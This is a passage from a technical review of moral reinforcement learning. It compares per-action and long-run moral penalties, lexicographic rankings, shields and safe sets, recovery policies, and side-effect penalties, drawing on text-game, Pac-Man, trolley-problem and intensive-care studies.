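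A designer can try to learn the trade-off from examples instead of stating it, but the result may be unreliable if the examples contain few violations. Singh and colleagues fitted a function to pairs of runs labelled by which was better. Where the examples included many violations, the function rated runs sensibly. In a third task, no example run contained more than one violation, and the function rated a run with three violations above an equally successful run with one (−21.9 against −26.2). The labels came from the researchers' own rule, so the error came from the lack of bad examples, not from a disagreement about values. A function learned from a well-behaved robot's records would have the same gap, and would be least reliable for runs with serious or repeated violations, where reliability matters most.

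### When severities are not on one scale

All the methods so far add different wrongs into one total. Severity labels like those in the Infocom games only rank wrongs, so a designer could reasonably count the grave wrong at the courier's crossing as 100 instead of 3. The robot would then choose the fast road only at weights below about 0.01. If the average moral cost were limited to 2, the robot would take the fast road on about one delivery in 100 instead of one in two.

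Ranking the total moral penalty above the task doesn't remove the problem, because the robot's choice still depends on the penalties' relative sizes. Suppose one course of action involves a single grave wrong and another involves four trespasses. If the grave wrong has a penalty of 3, the robot prefers it to the trespasses, but if the penalty is 100, the robot prefers the trespasses. Neufeld's proof covers multiplying every penalty by the same number, not changing one penalty relative to another.

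Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. A single moral reward can represent only one kind of moral reason, but people recognise several kinds, such as promises and harms, and it may not be possible to add these up. Someone who breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child does the right thing but still has a reason to apologise. Combining the promise and the rescue into one total would lose that reason.

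One response is to keep a separate penalty for each kind of wrong and rank the kinds. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2021 guarantee to several moral values. Its example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement is the vehicle's own task. The vehicle's behaviour changes with the order of the values. The designer has to choose that order but doesn't have to specify how much of one value is worth a given amount of another.

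Weights can have the same effect as a ranking if they are far enough apart. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses such weights to score agents in 98 variations on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three others, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander and saves the five. If the rule against pushing people ranks above the rule to minimise deaths, the formula gives them weights of 200 and 1. A third rule ranked above both would need a weight of 20,200, and a fourth about 2 million.

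With such weights, the lower rules barely affect the score. Pushing the bystander scores 0.004 out of 1, diverting the trolley scores 0.997 and doing nothing scores 0.995. This is the intended order, but two additional deaths change the score by only 0.002. An agent learning from noisy estimates could easily miss such a small difference, and so could a person reading the results.

Almost everything a courier robot does on a public road carries some tiny chance of killing someone. If killing ranks strictly above every other kind of wrong, then even a robot with perfect estimates should break any number of promises to lower that chance from two in a billion to one in a billion. Setting a separate limit for each kind of wrong avoids this problem, since the designer can allow a very small probability of a death and, independently, one trespass per delivery.

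When no policy can meet all the separate limits, a constrained decision process doesn't specify which limit matters more. Tercan and Prabhu suggest ranking the limits. The program first checks whether any policy can meet the most important limit, then adds the others in order of importance until no policy can meet them all. A courier that couldn't meet both limits would then meet the one on deaths and exceed the one on trespassing.

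## Experiments with immediate and long-run moral penalties

To test whether an agent should count later wrongs, an experimenter needs to compare two agents that differ only in whether they count them. Comparing an agent that has a penalty with one that has none can only show whether penalties work. Four studies have trained agents with long-run moral costs or with moral penalties in the reward, using text adventures, Pac-Man and simulated trolley problems. Most of these agents did less wrong than agents trained on the task alone, but none of the studies varied only the penalty's horizon.

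### A learned long-run cost in text games

Li and colleagues introduce the two kinds of policy with a diagram in which an immoral first step leads to a higher reward and fewer wrongs than an innocent one. An agent with no penalty would therefore take the better path for its reward alone, and only a heavy per-action penalty would deter it. The courier's original choice is harder because the fast road brings the highest reward and does the most harm. The diagram illustrates an argument rather than a recorded game, so it doesn't show how often the games contain such choices.

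The agent itself uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning method that divides the work between two kinds of network. A critic estimates Q-values, and an actor gives a probability to each command that CALM proposes. The moral network described earlier estimates a long-run moral cost for every command on the list. The actor learns to prefer commands with a high Q-value and a low long-run cost, and gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The probabilities that best serve this aim are

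π(a | s) ∝ exp([Q(s, a) − λ · Q_C(s, a)] / T)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and T, the temperature, sets how much variety the agent keeps.

This makes the method closely related to the artificial conscience. If the discount factor for moral cost is 0, Q_C is 1 for an immoral command and 0 for any other. With T = 1, the formula is then the 2021 softmax with perfect labels and a penalty of λ. A higher discount factor extends the penalty to earlier choices that lead to an immoral command. In the example of the house whose door locks behind the agent, walking in is not itself immoral and has a Q-value of roughly 4.5. With λ = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the immoral action that must follow lowers this value by 9, so the agent goes to the park instead.

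The program adjusts λ to the cost limit as described earlier, but it estimates the long-run moral cost by averaging the moral network's predictions over a batch of stored situations rather than counting the wrongs in finished games. If the network predicts too few wrongs, λ can fall while the agent is misbehaving.

One version also uses meta-gradient learning to tune how fast λ changes. The program sets aside a fifth of each batch, updates the actor and λ on the rest, and then uses the reserved examples to work out whether a faster or slower change in λ would have produced a better actor. When the moral cost is above the limit, the rate of change in λ rises if a step towards less wrongdoing would also improve the actor on the reserved examples, and falls if it would make the actor worse.

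Li and colleagues used five of the 25 Infocom games, three for each comparison. They trained each version three times, for at most 15,000 steps.

| Comparison | Games | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, or long-run cost with λ starting at 10 | *Zork I*, *Suspect*, *Witness* | Fewer wrongs with the long-run cost; lower game scores in *Zork I* and *Witness*, the same score in *Suspect* |
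| Fixed per-action penalty of 5 or 10, or long-run cost with λ starting at 5 or 10 | *Zork I*, *Seastalker*, *Witness* | The choice between 5 and 10 affects Immorality more under the fixed penalty |
| Long-run cost with a constant or a self-tuned rate of change in λ | *Witness*, *Moonmist*, *Zork I* | Similar game scores; self-tuning reduces wrongs in *Witness* from both starting values, but in *Moonmist* only from 10 |

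Li and colleagues present these results as curves, without a table of averages, so readers have to judge the size of each effect by eye. Raising the batch size from 32 to 64 lowered Immorality further, especially when λ started at 5. They found no single group of settings that suited every game, and they name more stable performance as a goal for later work.

The researchers also trained the agent on a different measure of wrongdoing from the one they used to evaluate it. In training, they reduced the severity labels to 0 or 1, so every wrong carried the same penalty. For example, in one scene of *Zork I*, the agent is in a tree and drops a bird's nest with a jewelled egg inside, which is labelled a wrong of severity 1. This carries a penalty of 1 in training, as a murder would, but a murder adds 3 to the final Immorality score. An agent could therefore learn to avoid two minor wrongs by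 committing one serious one, which would make its score worse.

### Why these results do not isolate the horizon

The comparison with the unpenalised agent can't show that looking ahead helps, because a per-action penalty would also have reduced the number of wrongs. The comparison with fixed penalties comes closer, but Li and colleagues changed the learner as well as the penalty. The 2021 Q-learning agent had the fixed penalty and perfect labels, while the SAC agent had the long-run cost. They say they meant to compare how sensitive the methods are to their settings, not to compare the methods directly.

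The change of learner matters because SAC corrects one kind of short-sightedness by itself. When the door in the house example is unlocked, a Q-learning agent with unshaped targets values the walk to the house at 4.5 because of a burglary that the penalty will prevent. A SAC critic normally bases its target on what the actor will do next. Once the actor has learned to leave without stealing, the walk is worth about 0 and the agent prefers the park, even if the moral cost has no horizon. The agent needs a long-run moral cost to stay away only when the door is locked.

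The multiplier probably had little to do with the reported results either. Its learning rate was 0.0001, and the pseudocode updates it once per training step. Over 15,000 steps it can therefore move by at most

15,000 × 0.0001 × average excess = 1.5 × average excess,

where the excess is the predicted long-run cost minus the limit. If the agent were 1 unit over the limit throughout training, λ would go from 10 to 11.5. For two runs starting at 5 and 10 to end at the same value, the average excess in the run from 5 would have to be 3.3 units higher. That is a lot when each wrong counts as 1 and later wrongs count for less. In effect, Li and colleagues probably compared two nearly constant weights, about 5 and about 10.

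This estimate depends on how often the program updates λ. If the released code updated λ once for each of the eight copies of the game that ran in parallel, λ could move by 12 times the average excess. One line of the mathematics also multiplies each change by the current λ, unlike the main definition and the pseudocode. Under that rule, an average excess of 1 would raise λ from 10 to about 45. In the version with the self-tuned rate, λ could also move further because the rate doesn't stay at 0.0001.

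If λ hardly moved, something else, possibly the temperature, must explain why the starting value mattered less for the long-run method. For a single wrong, the formula divides the odds of a command by e^(λ/T). With T = 1, a penalty of 5 divides the odds by about 150 and a penalty of 10 by about 22,000, so the choice between them can matter. With T = 0.1, even a penalty of 5 divides the odds by e⁵⁰, so both penalties effectively ban the command. An agent with a low temperature would then be insensitive to the starting value whether or not it looked ahead.

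The games also left little room for improvement. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, a fixed penalty of 10 with perfect labels had reduced Immorality to 0.06 in *Zork I* and 0.13 in *Seastalker*. Of the three games used in the comparison with fixed penalties, only *Witness*, at 1.06, still had many wrongs to remove. A long-run cost could still have helped the agent earn more points for the same low level of wrongdoing, which would fit the diagram's argument. But Li and colleagues claim only that their method is less sensitive to the weight. They don't state the cost limit or the discount factor, so readers can't tell how far ahead the agent was looking.

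### Reward shaping and policy shaping

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues compared two penalties with different horizons, though for another purpose. Reward shaping subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action, which could affect the value of earlier choices. Policy shaping subtracted 10 from an immoral action's Q-value at the moment of choice. They averaged the results over all 25 games.

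| Penalty | Source of moral labels | Immorality | Percent Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from the reward | Classifier | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| 10 from the Q-value | Classifier | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| 0.5 from the reward | Human labels | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| 10 from the Q-value | Human labels | 0.13 | 3.52 |

With human labels, the agent with the longer horizon committed nearly ten times as much wrongdoing, but its penalty was also a twentieth of the size. In the earlier purse example, a penalty of 10 cut stealing from 88% of tries to about one in 3,000, while a penalty of 0.5 would cut it only to 82%.

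A penalty of 0.5 is also too small to have much effect on early choices. After discounting, a single forced violation several steps ahead lowers the value of the first step by less than half a point, while solving one puzzle can earn several points. An agent that foresaw the violation would usually still expect to gain by going ahead. Reward shaping also took effect more slowly, because the agent had to commit violations and learn from the lost reward, whereas policy shaping with human labels worked from the first step. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the penalty's horizon from the effects of its size and the need to learn.

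*Witness* is the only game in which reward shaping with human labels left less Immorality than policy shaping, 0.77 against 1.06. It is also the game where the most wrongdoing remained under the ban. One would expect this if some wrongs in *Witness* were forced and the agent with the shaped reward had learned to avoid the scenes where they happen. But Hendrycks and colleagues ran each method only once from each of the five starting points, and a gap of 0.29 in one game out of 25 could easily be luck. Examining the scenes where the agents did wrong might show which explanation is right.

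A stronger penalty in the reward would have made the comparison fairer, but these agents would still have been poorly suited to testing foresight. They completed less than 4% of the remaining game on average, and each episode ended after at most 100 commands, too soon to include the effects of a theft that causes trouble 300 moves later.

Starting the agents later in a game only partly solves this. An agent that starts 80% of the way along the expert's route reaches scenes from late in the game, but the expert has made all the choices that led there, so the agent never learns how its own early choices would have affected those scenes. The expert's route involves wrongs throughout, with an average Immorality of 22.76 from the beginning of a game and 5.52 from the 80% mark. A player able to finish a game would therefore have many more chances to set up or avoid a later wrong.

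Hendrycks and colleagues also plotted how Immorality grew within an episode. It accumulated at a nearly constant rate for agents with and without the artificial conscience, although they scored most of their points early. The steady rate suggests that most of the wrongs were isolated acts, such as dropping the nest, which a per-action penalty can prevent. If early mistakes had often trapped the agents, wrongs should have become more frequent as an episode went on. The rate is an average over many games, though, and could hide a few traps.

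### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Neufeld's experiments separate an immediate rule from a learned long-run penalty more clearly. In Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. A power pellet makes the ghosts harmless for a time, and the player can then eat them for extra points. Under Neufeld's rules, Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a ghost counts as eating a person. At each step, a program translates the state of the game and the rules into logic, and a theorem prover works out whether an action is forbidden.

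Neufeld uses this verdict in two ways. The supervisor described earlier removes forbidden actions during play as long as a permitted one remains. Alternatively, the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each forbidden action during training and uses these penalties to learn a long-run penalty. The small version of the game has a 5-by-3 grid, one randomly moving ghost, 11 food pellets and one power pellet. Winning adds 500 points, losing subtracts 500, and eating the ghost adds 200. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

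| Safeguard | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 441.7 | 0.851 |
| Filter alone | 46.6% | 25.2 | 0.0 |
| Learned long-run cost alone | 82.0% | 433.7 | 0.142 |
| Both | 86.3% | 448.2 | 0.001 |

The filter alone prevented every violation but made the agent play badly. Neufeld compares the agent to a car that has to turn back at a private road when it could have taken a permitted route from the start. With the long-run penalty alone, the agent learned to plan around the rule and won more games, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. With both safeguards, it played best and ate only one ghost in 1,000 games. Neufeld found that this was an accident: the ghost ran into Pac-Man just as he ate the power pellet.

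These results don't show that a long-run penalty prevents forced violations, because the small game contained hardly any. The filter allows a forbidden action only when no permitted one is left. The agent with only the filter ate no ghosts, so it must always have had a permitted action available. The agent with only the long-run penalty therefore probably ate ghosts because of learning errors, nearly all of which the filter corrected.

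The filtered agent's low win rate isn't a fair measure of immediate penalties either. The filter was applied only in the test games, so during training the agent had learned a way of playing that relied on being able to eat the ghost. A per-action penalty during training, like the artificial conscience's, might have let the agent adapt its play to the rule, but Neufeld did not test such an agent.

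Neufeld's proof that the size of the penalty doesn't change which policies are least wrongful is short. If V_p is a policy's expected total when each violation costs p, and V_q its total when each costs q, then

V_p = (p / q) · V_q

for every policy, so the order of the policies stays the same. In the small game, the moral costs of the agent without a safeguard and the agent with the long-run cost are 0.851 and 0.142 at a penalty of 1, and 85.1 and 14.2 at a penalty of 100.

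The size of the moral penalty still matters when the designer weighs it against the score. The agent without a safeguard scored 8.0 points more per game and ate 0.709 more ghosts. Its policy therefore has the higher combined total if the penalty per ghost is below about 11 points, and the other policy does if the penalty is higher. Under the theorem, the designer can avoid choosing a penalty size only when avoiding moral penalties ranks above the task. In the small game, agents using a strict ranking and a weighted sum happened to get identical results.

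The larger maze has two ghosts, blue and orange, and Pac-Man can get trapped between them. If the ghosts are harmless then, he has to eat one, which is a forced violation. The maze has too many states to store a separate value for each, so the agent estimates values from a few features, such as the number of ghosts within one step. Each agent trained for 300 games and played 1,000 test games.

| Safeguard | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
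|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 1,545.9 | 1.669 |
| Filter alone | 91.1% | 1,216.4 | 0.043 |
| Learned long-run cost alone | 91.9% | 1,228.4 | 0.034 |
| Both | 90.4% | 1,204.5 | 0.021 |

Neufeld concludes that the long-run cost works better than the filter, presumably because the agent learns to avoid some of the situations that would trap it. But Pac-Man ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games with the long-run cost and 43 with the filter, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent with both safeguards gives better evidence. When the filter is on, any ghost that Pac-Man eats should be either an accident or a forced violation. Adding the long-run cost reduced these cases from 43 to 21, which is harder to explain by luck in the test games. Of the results in these four studies, this one comes closest to showing that an agent can learn to avoid situations where every available action is a violation.

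Even so, foresight may explain less of the reduction than it seems to. The agent with the filter alone had learned to chase harmless ghosts for points. The filter stopped it from eating them but not from following them, so it may have got trapped more often than an agent with no interest in ghosts. A per-action penalty during training could remove some of that interest without any estimate of later moral penalties. Neufeld also doesn't explain why 41 of the 43 ghosts were orange when the rules protected both colours equally.

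The strict ranking failed in the larger maze. Pac-Man never tried to win. He stayed at his starting point, where he had no chance of breaking a rule and so incurred no moral penalty. A courier with the same priorities might never leave the depot, unless its designer counts the harm of failing to deliver medicine.

When Neufeld changed the rules to permit eating blue ghosts, the filter allowed it at once, and the agent ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones. The agent with the long-run cost trained under the new rules but still avoided both colours, because its features counted nearby ghosts without recording their colour. After Neufeld gave it a separate feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue ghosts and 0.020 orange ones per game. A long-run cost can only reflect distinctions in the agent's description of the state, while the filter applies the rules directly.

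### Trolley problems

MoralityGym, a set of 98 trolley-style problems by Rosen and colleagues, tests foresight better than the text games because the moral penalty often comes after the decision that causes it. The agent moves around a grid towards a goal worth 100 points, and on the way it can pull levers or push people, animals and robots. If it ignores a lever and walks on, it is penalized for the deaths only when the trolley hits, too late to prevent them. Pushing someone, by contrast, can break a rule immediately.

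The benchmark separates the training penalty from the score used to judge the agent. During training, the agent receives a penalty at the step where something goes wrong. Breaking a rule such as "do not push" is penalized only the first time in an episode, while the penalty for harm grows with the number of victims. To compute the score, the benchmark runs the trained policy for 100 episodes, measures how well it followed each rule, and combines the results with weights that strongly favour the highest-ranked rule. Researchers could use this score to judge agents with any horizon.

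Rosen and colleagues tested five kinds of agent on 14 combinations, each pairing a scenario with a ranking of rules. Four of the agents used versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps, or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which chooses each step to stay within a cost limit. The averages below weight each combination equally. A score of 1 means the agent fully followed every rule.

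| Agent | Average moral score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.45 | 0.051–0.955 |
| PPO, task reward only | 0.23 | 0.019–0.520 |
| PPO, fixed cost weight of 50 | 0.91 | 0.786–0.996 |
| PPO, Lagrange multiplier | 0.25 | 0.019–0.764 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 0.470–0.906 |

The agent with the fixed weight did best in all 14 combinations, and the agent with the multiplier did worse than random actions in 13. The three agents that learned from moral cost all used a discount factor of 0.99, so they looked equally far ahead, and the gap between 0.91 and 0.25 must have other causes. Such causes could easily hide any effect of the horizon in a comparison that changes several things at once.

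Rosen and colleagues don't isolate the cause of the multiplier's failure. In four combinations, the agent with the multiplier has the same score to three decimal places as the agent trained only on task reward, which suggests that the moral cost had little influence there. The multiplier started at 0.001 and may never have become large enough to matter. The two agents also came from different software libraries with different settings, so the results don't show that multipliers are generally worse than fixed weights.

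The random agent's high scores also need cautious interpretation. In one scenario it scored 0.955, while PPO trained on the task reward scored 0.192. The highest rule in that scenario forbids directly harming a person, and an agent that acts randomly may never happen to push anyone. The main results give the moral scores without the task returns, so they don't show which agents also reached the goal.

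### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared per-action and long-run penalties by training the same agent with each and keeping everything else fixed. *Stay Moral and Explore* doesn't make this comparison either, because its MorAL agent, described earlier, learns from longer stretches of behaviour by imitating selected playthroughs, which is a different learning method.

A researcher could compare immediate and long-run penalties with a small change to Li and colleagues' agent, by training its moral network with discount factors of 0, 0.9 and 0.99. λ would stay at 5, and the human labels, critic, actor, list of commands and length of training would also stay the same. With a factor of 0, the network would learn only to reproduce each command's label, so the penalty would depend only on the action itself. The researcher would then judge every version by its game score and its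 undiscounted total of wrongs, over far more than three runs, and count separately the wrongs committed when every remaining option was wrong.

The same weight can still produce penalties of different sizes. Suppose an action is a wrong of size 1 and leads to two more wrongs of the same size. At λ = 5, a per-action penalty subtracts 5 points for that action, while an undiscounted long-run penalty subtracts 15. The agent with the longer horizon might then behave better only because its penalty is heavier. To rule this out, the researcher could also train the per-action version at weights of 10, 20 and 50. If one of these versions matched the long-run agent on both wrongs and points, looking ahead would have added nothing. In the courier's original choice, no per-action weight would produce this match, because taking the fast road is not an immediate wrong and so has no penalty to increase.

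The choice of environment matters as much. In the Infocom games, agents that get through only a few per cent of the story would probably show little difference between discount factors. In many of the trolley problems, a factor of 0 should fail almost by design, since the deaths come after the last chance to pull the lever. That would confirm that long-run penalties work as intended, but not show how often agents need them. Neufeld's larger maze may be the most informative of the three, because its traps arise during ordinary play and an agent can finish the game without meeting one.

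## Keeping out of situations with no clean option

In Neufeld's larger maze, the Pac-Man agents could learn which positions tended to end in a trap only from penalties. A designer who knows a maze's layout and the ghosts' possible moves could instead work out those positions in advance and forbid every step that may lead to one. The designer only has to say which actions are clean, meaning that they involve no wrong, and not how serious each wrong is.

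### The safe set

A state is in the safe set if the agent can go on for ever from there using only clean options, whatever else happens. A program can find this set by starting with every state and deleting the ones that fail:

1. Delete every state that has no clean option.
2. Delete every state in which each clean option may lead to a deleted state.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

In symbols, K₀ is the set of all states, and each round keeps only

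Kₙ₊₁ = {s in Kₙ : some clean action in s leads only to states in Kₙ}

Every round except the last deletes at least one state, so the program must stop if there are finitely many states. The agent may then take any clean action that is certain to keep it in the set.

In the courier example, the program first deletes the crossing, where every option is a grave wrong. At the start, trespassing isn't clean, and the fast road is clean but leads to the crossing, so the program rules out both. Waiting for permission is clean and leads to a finished delivery, which counts as safe because the robot has nothing left to do. The start therefore stays in the set, and the robot waits. If the road had 40 stretches without an exit, the program would delete them one per round, working back from the crossing to the turn. If the robot could leave the road halfway by a clean route, the deletions would stop at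 that exit. The robot could then take the road as far as the exit, but it would have to turn off there.

This method excludes any state from which a wrong is unavoidable, however far in the future that wrong lies. A state is in the safe set only if its least wrongful continuation has a long-run moral cost of exactly zero, and discounting makes the cost of a distant wrong smaller but never zero.

The method fails when some wrong is unavoidable. Suppose the owner of the yard is away, and the robot has to choose between the road and trespassing. The only clean option at the start now leads to the crossing, so the program deletes the start as well. The robot is then outside the safe set before it moves, and the method doesn't rank trespassing as better than a grave wrong. Ranking them requires a graded penalty, such as the long-run penalties of 1 for trespassing and 3 for the road.

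A designer can recover some of this grading by running the program with a looser standard. If only moral costs above 1 count as wrong, trespassing is clean, the start stays in the set, and the robot crosses the yard. The designer would begin with the strictest standard and loosen it until the start stays in the set. This keeps the worst single wrong as small as possible but, like Keswani and colleagues' worst-violation cost, ignores how often wrongs are repeated.

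### Viability kernels and shields

Mathematicians studied similar sets before anyone applied them to learning agents. Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory deals with systems that must stay within limits, such as a fishery that has to keep both its fish stock and its income above a minimum. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. The basic theory leaves out chance, so one such course is enough. The safe set is more demanding because the agent must still have a clean way to continue after every possible outcome.

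Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, calculate such a set for a learning agent and enforce it with a program they call a shield. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing order and timing. An algorithm combines these rules with a simplified model of the environment to form a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses what happens next from everything the model allows. The safe set is the agent's winning region, the states from which it can keep to the rules however the environment responds.

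Their main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield blocks opening it when the level is above 93. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres before it can reopen, so once the tank has run low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Both rules apply while the level is still acceptable, just as the courier has to avoid the fast road while the road is still empty.

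Neufeld's filter, by contrast, stops Pac-Man from eating a ghost but lets him walk into a corner where he will have to eat one. A shield would block the walk if the ghosts could trap him there. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. A designer can add the second kind to an agent that is already trained. But an agent that trains with such a shield may never learn to choose safely by itself, so the shield has to stay on after training.

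The guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues count the game as won whenever the environment does something the model excludes, because no shield could be designed to handle it. If the courier's model includes an exit that roadworks have closed, the shield will let the robot onto the road, where it will have no safe action left. A designer can reduce this risk by modelling more possible events, but the shield will then forbid more actions.

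### Learned recovery policies

An agent can learn from experience when to turn back, even if nobody can write down a model of its environment. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses two policies. A task policy pursues the reward and proposes each action. Before the agent acts, a separate network estimates the chance that the action will lead it to break a constraint later, such as by hitting a wall or toppling a block. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy takes over and chooses actions meant to lower the risk.

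Unlike the safe set, this approach lets the agent take some risk below the threshold, and the estimate depends on how this particular agent behaves rather than on whether a clean way out exists. The network also needs examples of violations, which the researchers collected for the navigation tasks by deliberately steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. That is acceptable with plastic obstacles, but a designer can't stage injuries or thefts to teach a robot what leads to them, and would have to rely on simulations or records.

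In simulation, the method achieved 2 to 20 times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On a surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, it achieved three times as many, though with only three training runs per method. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. So the method had usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't prevent the violation.

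### Dead ends in intensive care

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* applies the same idea to records of real patients, where nobody can experiment. The researchers used data on 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, doctors had chosen one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

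One network estimated the values described earlier, which reflect the lowest achievable risk of death, and another estimated the highest achievable chance of recovery. The paper proves that if such estimates are exact, a doctor should choose a treatment no more often than the best remaining chance of a good outcome after it. For example, if a treatment leaves at most a 20% chance of a good outcome, the doctor should choose it at most 20% of the time. This rule limits the use of dangerous treatments without requiring knowledge of the best one, which could not be determined from the records.

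The researchers tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of whom were in the training data. The program raised a red flag when the estimates passed fixed thresholds.

| Measure | Patients who died | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Treatments flagged 24 hours before the end of the record | over 12% | 0.6% |
| Patients flagged as in a dead end up to 48 hours before | 2.7% | 0.2% |
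| Patients under a red flag for more than eight hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

If all the test patients had records at the 24-hour mark, the rates in the first row would give about 34 flags for patients who died and 16 for patients who lived. About one flag in three would then be a false alarm, despite the low error rates, because far more patients lived than died.

A red flag also doesn't mean death was certain. It required an estimated risk of death of only about 25%. The researchers warn against reading the flags as proof of a dead end, and they couldn't check whether another treatment would have saved a patient. Doctors sharply increased fluids and blood-pressure drugs at about the time the estimates began to fall. Those treatments may have done harm, or the doctors may have been reacting to patients who were already getting worse. The researchers did not test the method on patients from another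 hospital.

Logs from a courier robot would raise the same difficulty. If a hundred runs all ended in a collision, the robot never found a clean way off the fast road, but there might still have been one.

### Penalties for lost options

All these methods need someone to say which outcomes are bad. Researchers who study side effects try to manage without a full list, by penalising an agent for losing options in general. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of extra goals besides its task. For each goal, the agent learns a Q-value, which measures how well it could pursue that goal from now on. The penalty for an action is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

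penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The program divides this by the total value of the extra goals after doing nothing, multiplies it by a weight, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

Suppose the courier's extra goals are to reach the depot and to reach a charging station, and each has a value of 10 if the robot does nothing. The fast road has no exits, so taking it lowers the two values to 2 and 4. The penalty is (8 + 6) / 20 = 0.7 before weighting. Cutting through the yard lowers only one value, from 10 to 9, for a penalty of 0.05. The penalty discourages the fast road even though nobody has labelled the crossing as dangerous. But it barely penalizes the trespass, and it would penalize a harmless one-way street like the fast road. A designer could add such a penalty to a moral cost, but could not replace the moral cost with it.

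The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designer cares about. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues explain that goals tend to depend on the same things, so an action that does lasting damage makes many of them harder to achieve.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar measure by assuming that after the present task the agent will receive another, still unknown, and will have to start it from whatever state it has left behind. The agent earns a bonus for each possible future goal, equal to γ^N if it could reach that goal in N steps. With γ = 0.9, a goal five steps away counts as 0.59. If the agent has broken a vase, every goal that involves the vase counts as 0.

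This bonus can also cause harm. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. Once the diner has eaten the sushi, no future task can involve it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. The bonus for a goal becomes γ^max(N, N′), where N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal and N′ is the number the imaginary agent would need. The diner would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing, so the agent gains no bonus by saving it.

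The table gives the average number of harmful acts per episode once learning had settled. The second agent earns a bonus only for being able to return to the starting state.

| Bonus | Takes the sushi | Breaks a vase | Jams a box in a corner | Jams boxes (two-box puzzle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For a way back to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
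| For future tasks, compared with inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second agent fails for the same reason the safe set does when some wrong is unavoidable. Every way past the box makes the starting state unreachable, so the agent loses its whole bonus whichever way it pushes, and it takes the shortest route. The bonus for future tasks is graded, so an agent with that bonus pushes the box aside, because jamming it in a corner would rule out more goals.

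Robot planners can use the same reasoning to save effort. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to clear a block out of the way. A myopic planner puts it on the blue area, but the next task requires a different block there, so the robot has to move the first one again. A planner that accounts for the expected effort of later tasks puts the block somewhere else, although this takes slightly more effort at first.

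### Delayed effects and the choice of baseline

The result depends on the baseline, which is the situation the program compares with the agent's own. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that both obvious choices can go wrong. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent may try to stop other people from changing anything, as in the sushi example. If the baseline is a world where the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own good work. In one test, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would carry it to where it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

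A step-by-step baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it collects the reward, and has no reason to put it back. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is whole, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. By the step when the vase breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted at that step, so no single comparison shows that the agent broke it.

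The remedy is to simulate inaction. After each action, the program uses a model to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, and compares this with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at this step as well.

| | Vase immediately afterwards | Vase two steps later, after simulated inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent puts the vase on the belt | Whole | Broken |
| Agent does nothing | Whole | Whole |

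The second column shows the damage while the agent can still avoid it. If the courier keeps rolling unless it brakes, the same simulation would show a collision after it turns onto the fast road but none after it waits.

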